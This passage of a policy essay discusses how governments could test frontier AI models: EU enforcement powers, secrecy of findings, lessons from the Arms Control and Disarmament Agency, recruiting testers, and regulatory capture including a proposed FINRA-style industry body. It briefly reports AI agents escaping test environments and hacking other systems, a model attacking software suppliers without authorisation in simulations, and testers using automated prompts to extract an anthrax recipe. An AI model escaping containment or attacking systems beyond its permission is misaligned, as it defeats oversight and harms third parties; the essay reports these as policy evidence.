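The European Union has the strongest legal right of access. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Officials can demand documents and information. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model itself through its interface, source code or other technical means, or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

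The AI Office is a unit embedded in the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, which also promotes the European AI industry, so it has the same kind of mission conflict as CAISI in the Commerce Department. The Commission takes the formal decisions. The office also needs outside expertise, and METR lists technical assistance to the office among its partnerships.

These powers may soon face their first serious test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Officials had reportedly been asking both companies since at least October how they contain and test their models.

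Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction over such cases, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The companies' strongest argument would be that the agents were in testing when the incidents happened. The Commission could answer that attacking somebody else's computers goes beyond research, or that the same models later went on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the EU can compel access to a released model's code but may learn less about an unreleased one than METR learned by asking.

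Europe is also weaker on secret intelligence. The Commission has no spy service and depends on what member states choose to share. The AI Office could establish that a model can attack a power grid but not know that a hostile government is already planning to use it that way.

### When the findings are secret

Publishing a test result can be more dangerous than releasing the model, for example if the result describes a working attack on systems that nobody has repaired. American officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. So the same discovery may be a trade secret if a company's engineers make it and a state secret if the NSA does. A developer could learn that its model failed a classified test while the engineers who have to fix the fault lack clearance to read the details.

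CAISSI avoids some of this by doing unclassified evaluations, but it then depends on other agencies for the worst cases. A body that handles the whole problem needs cleared staff, secure premises and computers, and a way to pass usable warnings to people without clearances. It also needs protection from ordinary theft. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a government body should expect more capable attackers.

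The rule on publication matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers from the start: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. If a model could break into protected networks, the public might learn that it had failed the cyber test, the developer would learn which safeguards had failed, and only cleared officials would learn which real networks were exposed. The CFR essay recommends settling the rule before the first classified finding, because national security labels tend to spread when nobody has defined their limits.

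### How ACDA worked with other agencies' secrets

ACDA had the same difficulty from its first day, because it collected no intelligence of its own and needed the Atomic Energy Commission's approval to see nuclear weapons data. It got around this through full background investigations of its staff and through committees. Its director sat on the Verification Panel, which Henry Kissinger set up in 1969 to study what the United States could check under an agreement with the Soviet Union. The director's seat gave ACDA access to the government's technical studies, though Kissinger kept his private talks to himself.

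ACDA also produced evidence jointly with the departments that held the secrets. In 1967, ACDA and the Defense Department ran a field test, FT-34, to see whether inspectors could confirm that a country was destroying nuclear weapons. Inspection teams watched real and fake weapons being dismantled, under several levels of access. Closer access made the fakes easier to spot but exposed more classified design information. An examiner who wants to see how a company trained a model faces much the same trade-off.

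Congress later protected ACDA's right to reach its own conclusion from shared data. A 1977 amendment required the director to report to Congress on how far the United States could verify an arms control agreement, and on any serious decline in its ability to do so. He had to assume that the other side would use every method of concealment that the agreement did not expressly prohibit. The intelligence agencies still supplied most of the facts, but the director made the determination. The law did not require him to reveal intelligence sources or methods.

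Congress took a similar approach to the annual report, which ACDA came to prepare, on whether countries were keeping their agreements. The report had to be unclassified, with classified annexes where necessary, so the whole report could not be withheld because part of it was secret. Congress cared enough about this work to make special provision for it when ACDA closed.

An independent judgement can still be partisan. In 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report by ACDA's General Advisory Committee that accused the Soviet Union of a quarter-century of violations, while noting that no government agency had formally approved its methods or conclusions. The committee had seen secret evidence that most readers had not. This is a reason to give a second group of cleared experts the same evidence as an AI body, and to let them publish any disagreement.

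### Does the body need to sit in a security department?

One practical reason to put an AI body in an intelligence or defence department is that these departments already have cleared staff, secure buildings and knowledge of what hostile states are doing. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo also directed national security agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and protect frontier models from foreign adversaries. A testing body elsewhere would have to build many of the same relationships.

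The Energy Department has a narrower claim. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so its experts can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is dangerously accurate. Most outsiders can't legally access the information needed to make that judgment. Anthropic worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for nuclear questions. The department supplied secret knowledge without taking over the company's testing, and Anthropic still published an account of the filter's performance in 2025.

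Moving the whole body into the NSA would probably have serious drawbacks. NSA officials spend their careers in an organisation that rarely publishes. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to use a model's hacking ability, which a safety tester would want to restrict. The public has learned very little from the NSA-led process so far, though the NSA is not solely responsible for the framework's secrecy, because the White House controls its release.

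Britain's experience suggests that a body can get deep access without making this trade. AISI sits in the science and technology department, yet it tested Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and published an incident report on 4 August. Its access still depends on companies' cooperation, and outsiders can't judge how much secret intelligence it receives. The evidence for using a civilian department is therefore clearer for testing AI models than for judging foreign threats.

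The Federation of American Scientists proposes an arrangement between the two. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models for the government in their existing facilities, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Using them would add time and cost, and since the Defense Department would designate them, they might be reluctant to contradict it. But they would provide a second check on the NSA's judgements without publishing the tests.

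Lawmakers could put the main testing body in a civilian department or a standalone agency, and give it a small cleared unit that works inside the intelligence agencies' buildings. The law should entitle the unit to relevant intelligence and the body to all six levels of access at the companies, and should allow a quick appeal to a judge over trade secrets. After every major test, the body should publish an unclassified conclusion, state how confident it is, and disclose whether the conclusion depends on withheld evidence. METR already had the right to make that last disclosure at Anthropic. A public body should also have an outside reviewer who can overrule redactions, so that neither the company nor the agency that owns a secret makes the final decision about what the public may learn.

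## Recruiting and keeping technical experts

Access to models and records is useful only to a body whose staff can understand what they find. Much of the skill they need is in measuring what a model can do. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new OpenAI model.

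Staff also need to know how AI companies work, including which records exist and who can explain a strange result. Someone has to remember past decisions, such as which tests officials accepted for an earlier model and what the company promised in return. Almost no employer outside government pays for knowledge of these decisions, although AI companies pay very well for people who can test models.

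### Why an official would become an expert

In *Slackers and Zealots*, the political scientists Gailmard and Patty (2007) built a mathematical model of why civil servants would bother to learn things useful mainly in their current job. In the model, a legislature decides how much freedom to give an official. The outcome depends on the official's choice and on circumstances that only an expert can foresee, and becoming an expert takes effort. Some officials, the "zealots", care about the policy itself, while the "slackers" care only about material rewards and could earn more elsewhere.

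The legislature cannot tell whether it has hired a slacker or a zealot, but it can give more freedom to officials who become experts. Slackers don't value that freedom, so they don't become experts, and they leave. Zealots value it because they can use it to move policy towards what they want. The legislature therefore gets either experts with strong opinions or no experts. Gailmard and Patty conclude that "neutral competence", the traditional ideal of the civil service, is impossible under these conditions.

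A simplified version, which ignores anything the official gains while still learning, shows what the decision depends on. An official becomes an expert if

*p* × (*V* − *G*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of keeping the job, *V* is what influence over policy is worth to the official, *G* is the pay given up by staying, and *c* is the cost of learning. Suppose influence is worth $150,000 a year to her, she gives up $50,000 in pay, and learning costs her the equivalent of $40,000. With a 90 per cent chance of keeping her job she expects to gain $90,000, so she learns. With a 30 per cent chance she expects $30,000 and doesn't bother. If her job is safe but the pay gap grows to $120,000, her expected gain falls to $27,000 and she doesn't bother either. A slacker, for whom *V* is zero, never does.

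Gailmard and Patty's argument seems to favour agencies with a single mission, though they did not compare them with agencies that have several. A person who cares about AI safety can expect more influence in an agency that works only on safety. In a department with other aims, a superior may use her work to support a policy she dislikes, or move her to other work. The US testing centre's staff had reasons to worry about both their influence and their job security in 2026, when the centre lost its new director and its right to publish.

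A body with a single mission may fill up with zealots, as Robert Lovett warned Congress about ACDA in 1961. One remedy is a second group of experts with different sympathies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a similar arrangement for arms control, in which a research group in the Pentagon would study the military implications of American proposals.

Gailmard and Patty's model probably exaggerates the problem for AI testing, since it has only two types of people. A scientist who wants to measure an AI model correctly and doesn't much mind the result fits neither. Gailmard and Patty also limit their claim to skills that lose at least some of their value outside the job, because the labour market already rewards portable ones. A slacker might therefore learn to test AI models very well and then sell that skill to an AI company. In a related model, Cameron, de Figueiredo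 and Lewis (2016) found that agencies need quite different pay and promotion rules depending on whether their experts' knowledge is valuable in the private sector.

### ACDA's specialists before and after the merger

ACDA never had more than 250 full-time posts, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The State Department's arms control staff had never exceeded 500, when about 200,000 people worked in American intelligence. But ACDA had a bureau of scientists, which the State Department lacked. It also had its own lawyers, who kept an exhaustive record of past negotiations and knew the terms of every agreement. Few other employers would pay for a lawyer's knowledge of why negotiators chose a particular phrase.

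John Holum, ACDA's last director, expected this expertise to survive the 1999 merger. He had negotiated a plan that was supposed to protect the specialists' jobs and careers, and he then ran the merged organisation as an under secretary of state. By 2013 he had concluded, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, that the merger had failed. He wrote that ACDA's technical expertise was rapidly disappearing because specialists were retiring or leaving in frustration and recruitment was slow, and he doubted that anyone could rebuild the lawyers' office.

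His explanation is mostly about careers. The State Department employs Foreign Service officers, who are diplomats and change posts every few years, and civil servants, who can stay in one field. The 2009 article argues that rotation works well in embassies and regional bureaus but makes it hard to keep people who know the history and technical detail of arms control. A 2008 article in The Foreign Service Journal points out that diplomats could enter the senior ranks with experience in more than one region but no policy job in a field like arms control. Holum says that diplomats who spent years mastering the subject often saw their careers stall.

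Civil servants could stay long enough to become experts, but the department tended to give senior posts to diplomats and leave the specialists to draft talking points and answer questions. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, these specialists had little freedom to use what they knew. Holum thinks a technical expert can learn to negotiate more easily than a generalist on a three-year posting can learn the technical material.

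The main independent study is Leon Ratz's *Organizing for Arms Control* (2013), a discussion paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Drawing on case studies and wide-ranging interviews, Ratz concluded that the merger had weakened the government's analysis and decision-making on arms control. In passages that Holum quotes, Ratz writes that "by most accounts" the department had struggled to recruit and keep technical experts, and describes a "crowding out" of expertise. Holum adds that Ratz attributed this partly to the fact that there were fewer senior posts and a growing share went to diplomats.

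Interviews are good evidence of why specialists felt unwelcome, but much weaker evidence of how many left because of the merger, since some would have retired from an independent ACDA too. Many of the published critics also knew one another. Norman Wulf, who had helped negotiate the merger for ACDA, led a task force that produced a critical report by Wulf, Rust and Ward (2008). Two former ACDA directors, Holum and Ralph Earle, commented on drafts.

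James Goodby also took part in that task force's discussions, but he is a more useful witness because he has criticised ACDA as well. In The GW Hatchet's *Experts in U.S. nuclear policy talk arms control, disarmament* (2021), he says the agency had a negative role in arms control, although elsewhere he has credited it with speeding up the test ban. He led the group that designed the merger. The group argued that absorbing ACDA would give the State Department a team of technical experts, but more than twenty years later Goodby was unsure whether such a team had ever appeared.

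Politics explains some of the decline. Holum blames officials who took office in 2001 and disliked formal arms control, and a 2005 reorganisation that government auditors later criticised. An independent ACDA would have faced the same president. When the Trump administration planned another reorganisation in 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised concerns about the proposed cuts to the department's skilled workforce but not about the changes to its arms control office.

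The career system still seems to have done real damage without producing expert diplomats. The former ambassador Laura Kennedy, in *Getting State Back into Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, writes that the department's capacity has declined, particularly in the Foreign Service. Diplomats had little career incentive to specialise, and specialists were unlikely to reach leadership positions.

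A host department could avoid this by giving its experts a separate career ladder. The Foreign Service Journal proposed one in 2009, with civil servants in most leadership posts below the political appointees. The department would recruit exceptional people even when no negotiations were under way, as the armed forces recruit officers in peacetime.

### How AISI built its staff inside a department

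Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest evidence that a government can recruit good experts without a standalone agency. It is an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and is not one of the two parts that DSIT's annual report (2026) lists as functionally independent. The department's first priority is growth, so the potential mission conflict is much the same as at the US Commerce Department. Yet by spring 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI lists a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

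The American centre has strong people but far fewer of them than AISI. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff, which would put the American centre at around 30 people. The New York Times reports a total of roughly 100 AISI employees, while the department counts more than 100 technical staff alone.

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ because only some count a loan to the American centre. The centre has an appropriation of $10 million a year and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, so it had about $15 million to spend in 2026. AISI has £66 million a year, or about $88 million. Transformer counted the loan and found that AISI had almost six times as much. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November counted only the appropriation and put the ratio at about eight. AISI's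 published figure would make it closer to nine, so the Associated Press may have used a lower British total.

The gap will probably widen. The loan is temporary, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October, without specifying how many years it would cover. In Congress, one bill would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million. A broader draft would authorise $100 million, which would give the two bodies roughly equal funding.

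AISI's influence was clearest at the end of November. Its directors sent the prime minister a letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham told the committee that he had decided to speak out partly because of AISI and partly because of conversations with AI companies and other leaders. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

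This influence doesn't seem to depend entirely on one person. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave AISI an unusually direct link to him. She then gave up both full-time jobs and became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors' letter still reached Burnham two months later. AISI has also kept its standing under three prime ministers from two parties, though none of them was hostile to it.

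Gailmard and Patty's argument helps explain how an embedded unit could recruit so well. In its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, the AI Security Institute offers researchers direct influence on how governments handle frontier AI, early access to models, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. All of these raise *V*, and a department can offer them if ministers allow it. The offer to publish is credible because the institute still publishes. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked software suppliers without authorisation.

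But good staff cannot make up for a lack of power over companies. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. A standalone agency with the same staff and no power over companies could not have stopped xAI either.

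### Competing with AI companies' pay

AISI usually pays between £65,000 and £145,000, combining a base salary with a technical allowance. An expert at the top level gets a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The department pays pension contributions of 28.97 per cent on the base salary only, so this allowance costs it about £20,000 a year less than an equivalent rise in base pay.

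The top of the pay scale is about $195,000. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. If a typical offer to a leading researcher is $2 million a year, the gap is about $1.8 million. Closing it for 100 people would cost $180 million a year, roughly twice AISI's annual budget. Hiring five people at $2 million each would use up the American centre's $10 million appropriation, leaving no money for computers.

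Governments cannot match the top offers from companies, but they don't need to. Most engineers don't get offers that large, and a researcher who has already made money at a company may not mind earning less for a few years. A government can narrow the pay gap enough that people who want the work can afford to take it. A body that pays badly selects for people who are rich or who feel very strongly about its mission. Better pay lets people with milder convictions justify taking the job, which makes the staff less zealous on average.

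Special pay authority is the simplest remedy, and AISI's allowance is a good model. Apart from the expense, the main drawback is resentment. A tester may earn nearly twice as much as a colleague on the same base salary elsewhere in the department, and sometimes more than her own manager. An allowance is also easy to cut when budgets are tight, so Congress should write an American version into the body's founding law.

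**Fixed terms** suit people who want to serve for a few years and then return to research or industry. Some AISI staff describe their jobs as a "tour of duty". But the body loses institutional knowledge whenever experts leave. If 100 experts each stay for three years, it has to replace about 33 a year, and if each needs six months to learn its procedures, they spend a sixth of their time learning. People who know they will leave also have little reason to study past decisions, and rotation caused the same problem at the State Department.

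Secondments let experts work temporarily for a government body without giving up their jobs at a university or another agency. DSIT runs an Expert Exchange Programme for outside specialists, and some people at the AI Security Institute work on secondment or consulting contracts. Secondments can be cheap, particularly if the home employer keeps paying the salary. But the expert still has a job to return to, and if that job is at an AI company, the government body may have to keep her from working on the models she understands best.

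**Contractors** are the quickest way to get a rare skill, for example when a model suddenly improves at biology and nobody on staff can judge its answers. They charge more per day, and much of what they learn leaves with them. The body also needs its own experts, as ACDA had, to judge contractors' work.

Hiring rules can matter as much as pay. AISI can consider applicants of any nationality, and a 25-year-old American leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. AISI requires a basic security check for everyone and higher clearance only for some roles. ACDA's recruits could wait up to nine months for clearance. Few AI researchers with another offer would wait that long, so an American body should let new staff start on unclassified work while they wait for clearance.

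The best employment terms depend on the kind of expertise. Special pay and terms of a few years make sense for model testers, since their techniques go out of date quickly and recent experience at a company is valuable. Lawyers, records staff and the people who manage long relationships with companies need secure jobs and a path to the most senior posts, because their knowledge takes years to build and has little value elsewhere. Either a standalone agency or an embedded unit could hire on these terms, but the law should give the head of an embedded unit control over hiring and promotion, because the host department's usual rules will favour its established career paths.

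## Guarding against capture by the AI industry

A body that hires from AI companies and tests the models they choose to share may gradually adopt their views. It is captured if, over many decisions, the companies' interests explain the outcomes better than the evidence does. Capture is easy to allege where it doesn't exist, because a single decision can favor a company for good reasons. An official who lets a company release a model on schedule, as it wanted, may be regulating well even if the company openly lobbied her and she worked closely with its engineers. She may have needed the engineers' help to test the model, and she may have honestly concluded from the results that it was safe.

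### What would count as proof

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He reasoned that each firm in a small industry gains enough from a favourable rule to organise and offer politicians money and votes, while each member of the public loses too little to oppose it. He considered barriers against new competitors one of the main favours an industry seeks. He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found looser limits where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks posed less of a threat to railways.

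That result fits capture, but it also fits ordinary politics, since legislators may have been representing their farmers. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They argue that anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The evidence should also show that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good, so an agency with a capture problem may be worth repairing.

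The public record on the American testing centre does not meet this standard. In 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the centre's name and told it to oppose burdensome foreign rules. AI companies may have welcomed both changes, but that doesn't mean they caused them. The end of the export controls on Mythos and Fable is a better candidate for capture, because Anthropic had openly objected to them as excessive, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. But the government has not published the test results, so outsiders cannot say whether the public interest required the controls.

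### How a regulator comes to favour the industry

The prospect of a job in industry is the most familiar route to capture, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Those who later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because winning hard cases advertised their skill. However, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts had inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. AI testers are more like the analysts, because their most likely private employers are the companies whose models they test.

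Excluding everyone with industry experience would be a poor way to prevent capture, because most people learn how frontier models work by holding a job in the industry. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. A past job at one company may bias an official towards it or against its rivals. A narrower rule could keep testers away from a former employer's models and require a paid waiting period before they join a company whose models they have tested.

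Companies can influence officials who depend on them for information, even those who never want to leave government. If a company can refuse access to its next model, testers have a reason to soften their report on the current one. METR acknowledged a version of this problem when it wrote that criticising Anthropic's redactions might affect its access later.

Capture through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, is the hardest kind to detect. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people whom they see as part of their own group, who have higher status or whom they know socially. Frontier AI testers often trained alongside company researchers and admire their work. An outside critic with an equally good argument may sound less expert to them.

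Control over a regulator's funding can also protect a company after examiners have found problems. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised. According to a Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but the office did not force it to fix its lending before it collapsed. The fees were compulsory, but a bank could move to another regulator by changing its legal charter, and the office would then lose that bank's fees.

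### Why removal protection is not enough

Lawyers have traditionally treated removal protection as the mark of an independent agency. Rachel Barkow disputes this emphasis in *Insulating Agencies* (2010). Removal protection guards against pressure from the president, but a well-organised industry can also work through Congress, the agency's budget or the career hopes of its staff. Barkow therefore looks for features that make up for the public's weaker organisation:

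- a source of money that the industry cannot easily persuade Congress to cut;
- rules on who may join the agency and where they may work afterwards;
- the power to collect and publish data, which gives the public and the press something to act on;
- outside monitors, such as state attorneys general, who can enforce the law if the agency won't.

Commissioners of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Barkow discusses, were protected from removal from the agency's creation in 1972. The agency still had little money and could not easily warn the public. It lost more than half its staff between 1980 and 2007, and the law required it to consult a manufacturer before publishing information that identified the manufacturer's product.

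Barkow's argument matters more now that presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The American testing centre falls short on most of the items on her list. It cannot compel companies to give it data, in June it lost the right to publish its assessments of particular models, and it depends on Congress each year for its $10 million appropriation. State attorneys general could be useful monitors, but only while state AI laws remain in force.

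### One industry or many

The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992) that an agency that regulates a single industry is easier to capture. Its staff deal with the same firms every day, and the agency shrinks if the industry does. In an agency that regulates many industries, firms with opposing interests can check each other.

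The Office of Thrift Supervision fits this theory well, but the Minerals Management Service does not. It sat in the Interior Department, which also answers to conservationists, ranchers and Native American tribes, yet it still put drilling ahead of safety. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers thousands of products, and its broad remit did not protect it from capture either. When an agency regulates many industries, each one may care intensely about the rule that affects it while no outside group follows the agency as a whole.

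A regulator may be better able to resist capture when lax regulation would hurt someone powerful. Banks, for instance, would suffer if an AI model made it easy to break into their networks, and they have the money and lawyers to complain. The Treasury listens to banks, so it might resist capture by AI companies on cyber risks better than an AI-only agency would. This advantage would be much smaller for biological weapons, since no industry has a comparable stake in preventing an attack. The Treasury's record is also mixed, given that Bessent reportedly pressed to restore access to Mythos and Fable. An AI-only agency would lack opposition from other industries, so the law creating it would need to compensate by requiring public members, outside monitors and published findings.

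### Early evidence from AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine companies' management of information, and seven cultural capture through status. The experts worried mostly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules or rules that favoured some goals over others.

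These interviews record what informed people believed, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The sample is small, and in 2024 there was hardly any federal AI regulation to capture. The proposals of 2026 are a more concrete case. In April, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, suggested a supervised industry body. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, and its most famous scientist campaigned for it in July. Within days, Bloomberg reported a similar plan inside the administration. Google appears to have shaped the administration's agenda, though the idea did not start with the company, and officials had already spent weeks looking for an alternative to improvised export controls.

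### The plan for a FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Membership is compulsory, members' fees fund it, and the SEC supervises it. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. The AI industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but Thomas notes in an earlier Lawfare article that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

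In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the money. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test models for cyber, biological and other serious dangers. Submitting models would become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary, and hoped it would be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

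Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and David Sacks all praised the proposal, which Sacks preferred to direct government regulation. Stigler would have been suspicious of a regulator with so much support from those it would regulate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The administration's version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, would have created an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. Bloomberg's sources said the plan would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards. They did not explain who would pay for the regulator, what its tests would involve or what the SEC would do. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, however, the law professor Gadinis (2026) describes a body that would answer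 to a Treasury official rather than the SEC.

The SEC has more experience supervising industry regulators than any other agency. But Thomas notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological abilities. It could check whether the new body had followed its procedures, but it would struggle to notice that a test was too easy. Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing centre.

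By late August, officials had circulated a draft order but made no further progress, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) also described the plan as stalled in *US still pinning down AI approach*. About a month later, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and called for "tremendous self-regulation", as Gold and Talcott (2026) report in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but the accord gave no agency the power to impose any. It kept the industry's part of the FINRA model but left out the compulsory membership and the supervisor. Jay Clayton's task force may still permit the companies to set up an industry body.

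### The case for an industry body

Supporters argue that a private body can move faster than a federal agency because the people writing its rules already understand the technology. Thomas admits that an industry body has little reason to keep improving its rules once it has met the legal minimum. He would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write one itself if the body's response was inadequate, which companies would usually want to avoid.

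The second advantage of an industry body is that it could pay higher salaries. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer, and doubts that Congress would allow that salary for civil servants. An industry body could also avoid the annual budget process. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that charges on members could fund testers and equipment while the government kept the final say over binding rules.

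Thomas also expects rivalry to help enforcement, since a company that finds a rule easy to follow will want its competitors to follow it too. This is plausible when the companies differ, but rivalry won't help when they all want the same thing, such as shorter tests before every release. A summary of his earlier proposal, *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, argues that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an industry body would at least require them to make their case in a formal process. That is a gain if the process is public, but companies could still lobby the supervisor and Congress.

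### Lessons from finance

Critics of FINRA say it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises people who sue brokerages, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Given its clients, SLCG may have counted too many, but the gap is still large.

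SLCG could make that check because complaints against brokers are public, but an outsider could not check classified tests of AI models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI body would produce it routinely. Secrecy would remove one of the best safeguards against capture, unless cleared reviewers from outside the body could repeat a sample of its tests.

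The CFR essay's closest comparison to companies paying their own evaluators is the credit rating industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued complex securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency that gave a harsh rating risked losing the next job to a competitor. FINRA is less exposed to this problem because brokerages cannot replace it with a more lenient regulator. The December accord is more exposed because each company hires its own external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

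The history of accounting standards suggests a partial solution. Gadinis describes how the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001, the people writing the standards worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. The American government could press AI companies in a similar way, for example by buying models only from companies whose auditors check them against an independently written standard.

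A slower danger is what Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift," in which the public board members' own conflicts of interest change over time and the whole board shifts with them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If one public governor sides with industry, the vote ties at 11 to 11; if two do, industry wins 12 to 10. Those governors could still meet the formal definition of independence, perhaps while hoping to work in the industry later.

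Thomas proposes long, staggered terms and a board on which public governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. But he would require each new public governor to win a majority of the industry governors' votes. If there were ten industry governors, five could block any candidate. This process would select people the companies respect, but probably few they fear. A judge, a university body or a congressional committee could choose some of the public governors instead.

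His plan is more careful about barriers to competitors. The supervisor, not the industry body, would decide which developers count as frontier companies and write the rules for models that anyone can download. Hassabis would let the standards body set its own threshold, which gives today's leading companies more chance to shape their future competition.

FINRA's history suggests that the supervisor has to grow stronger over time. The Cato Institute recounts that experience exposed gaps in the work of FINRA's predecessor, and that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the predecessor's rules and enforce the law directly. Steele (2026) concludes in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach Us* that a body like FINRA can be only one part of AI regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected that Hassabis had no precise timetable for ending the voluntary phase.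 The timetable also matters for capture, because a company has much more influence over a body it can leave.

### What happens if the largest company stops paying

Suppose four companies voluntarily fund an AI body in proportion to their size, giving it $200 million a year in total, a little over twice the budget of Britain's AISI.

| Company | Contribution | If A leaves and nobody fills the gap | If the others restore the budget |
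|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 million | $0 | $0 |
| B | $60 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| C | $40 million | $40 million | $67 million |
| D | $20 million | $20 million | $33 million |
| Total | $200 million | $120 million | $200 million |

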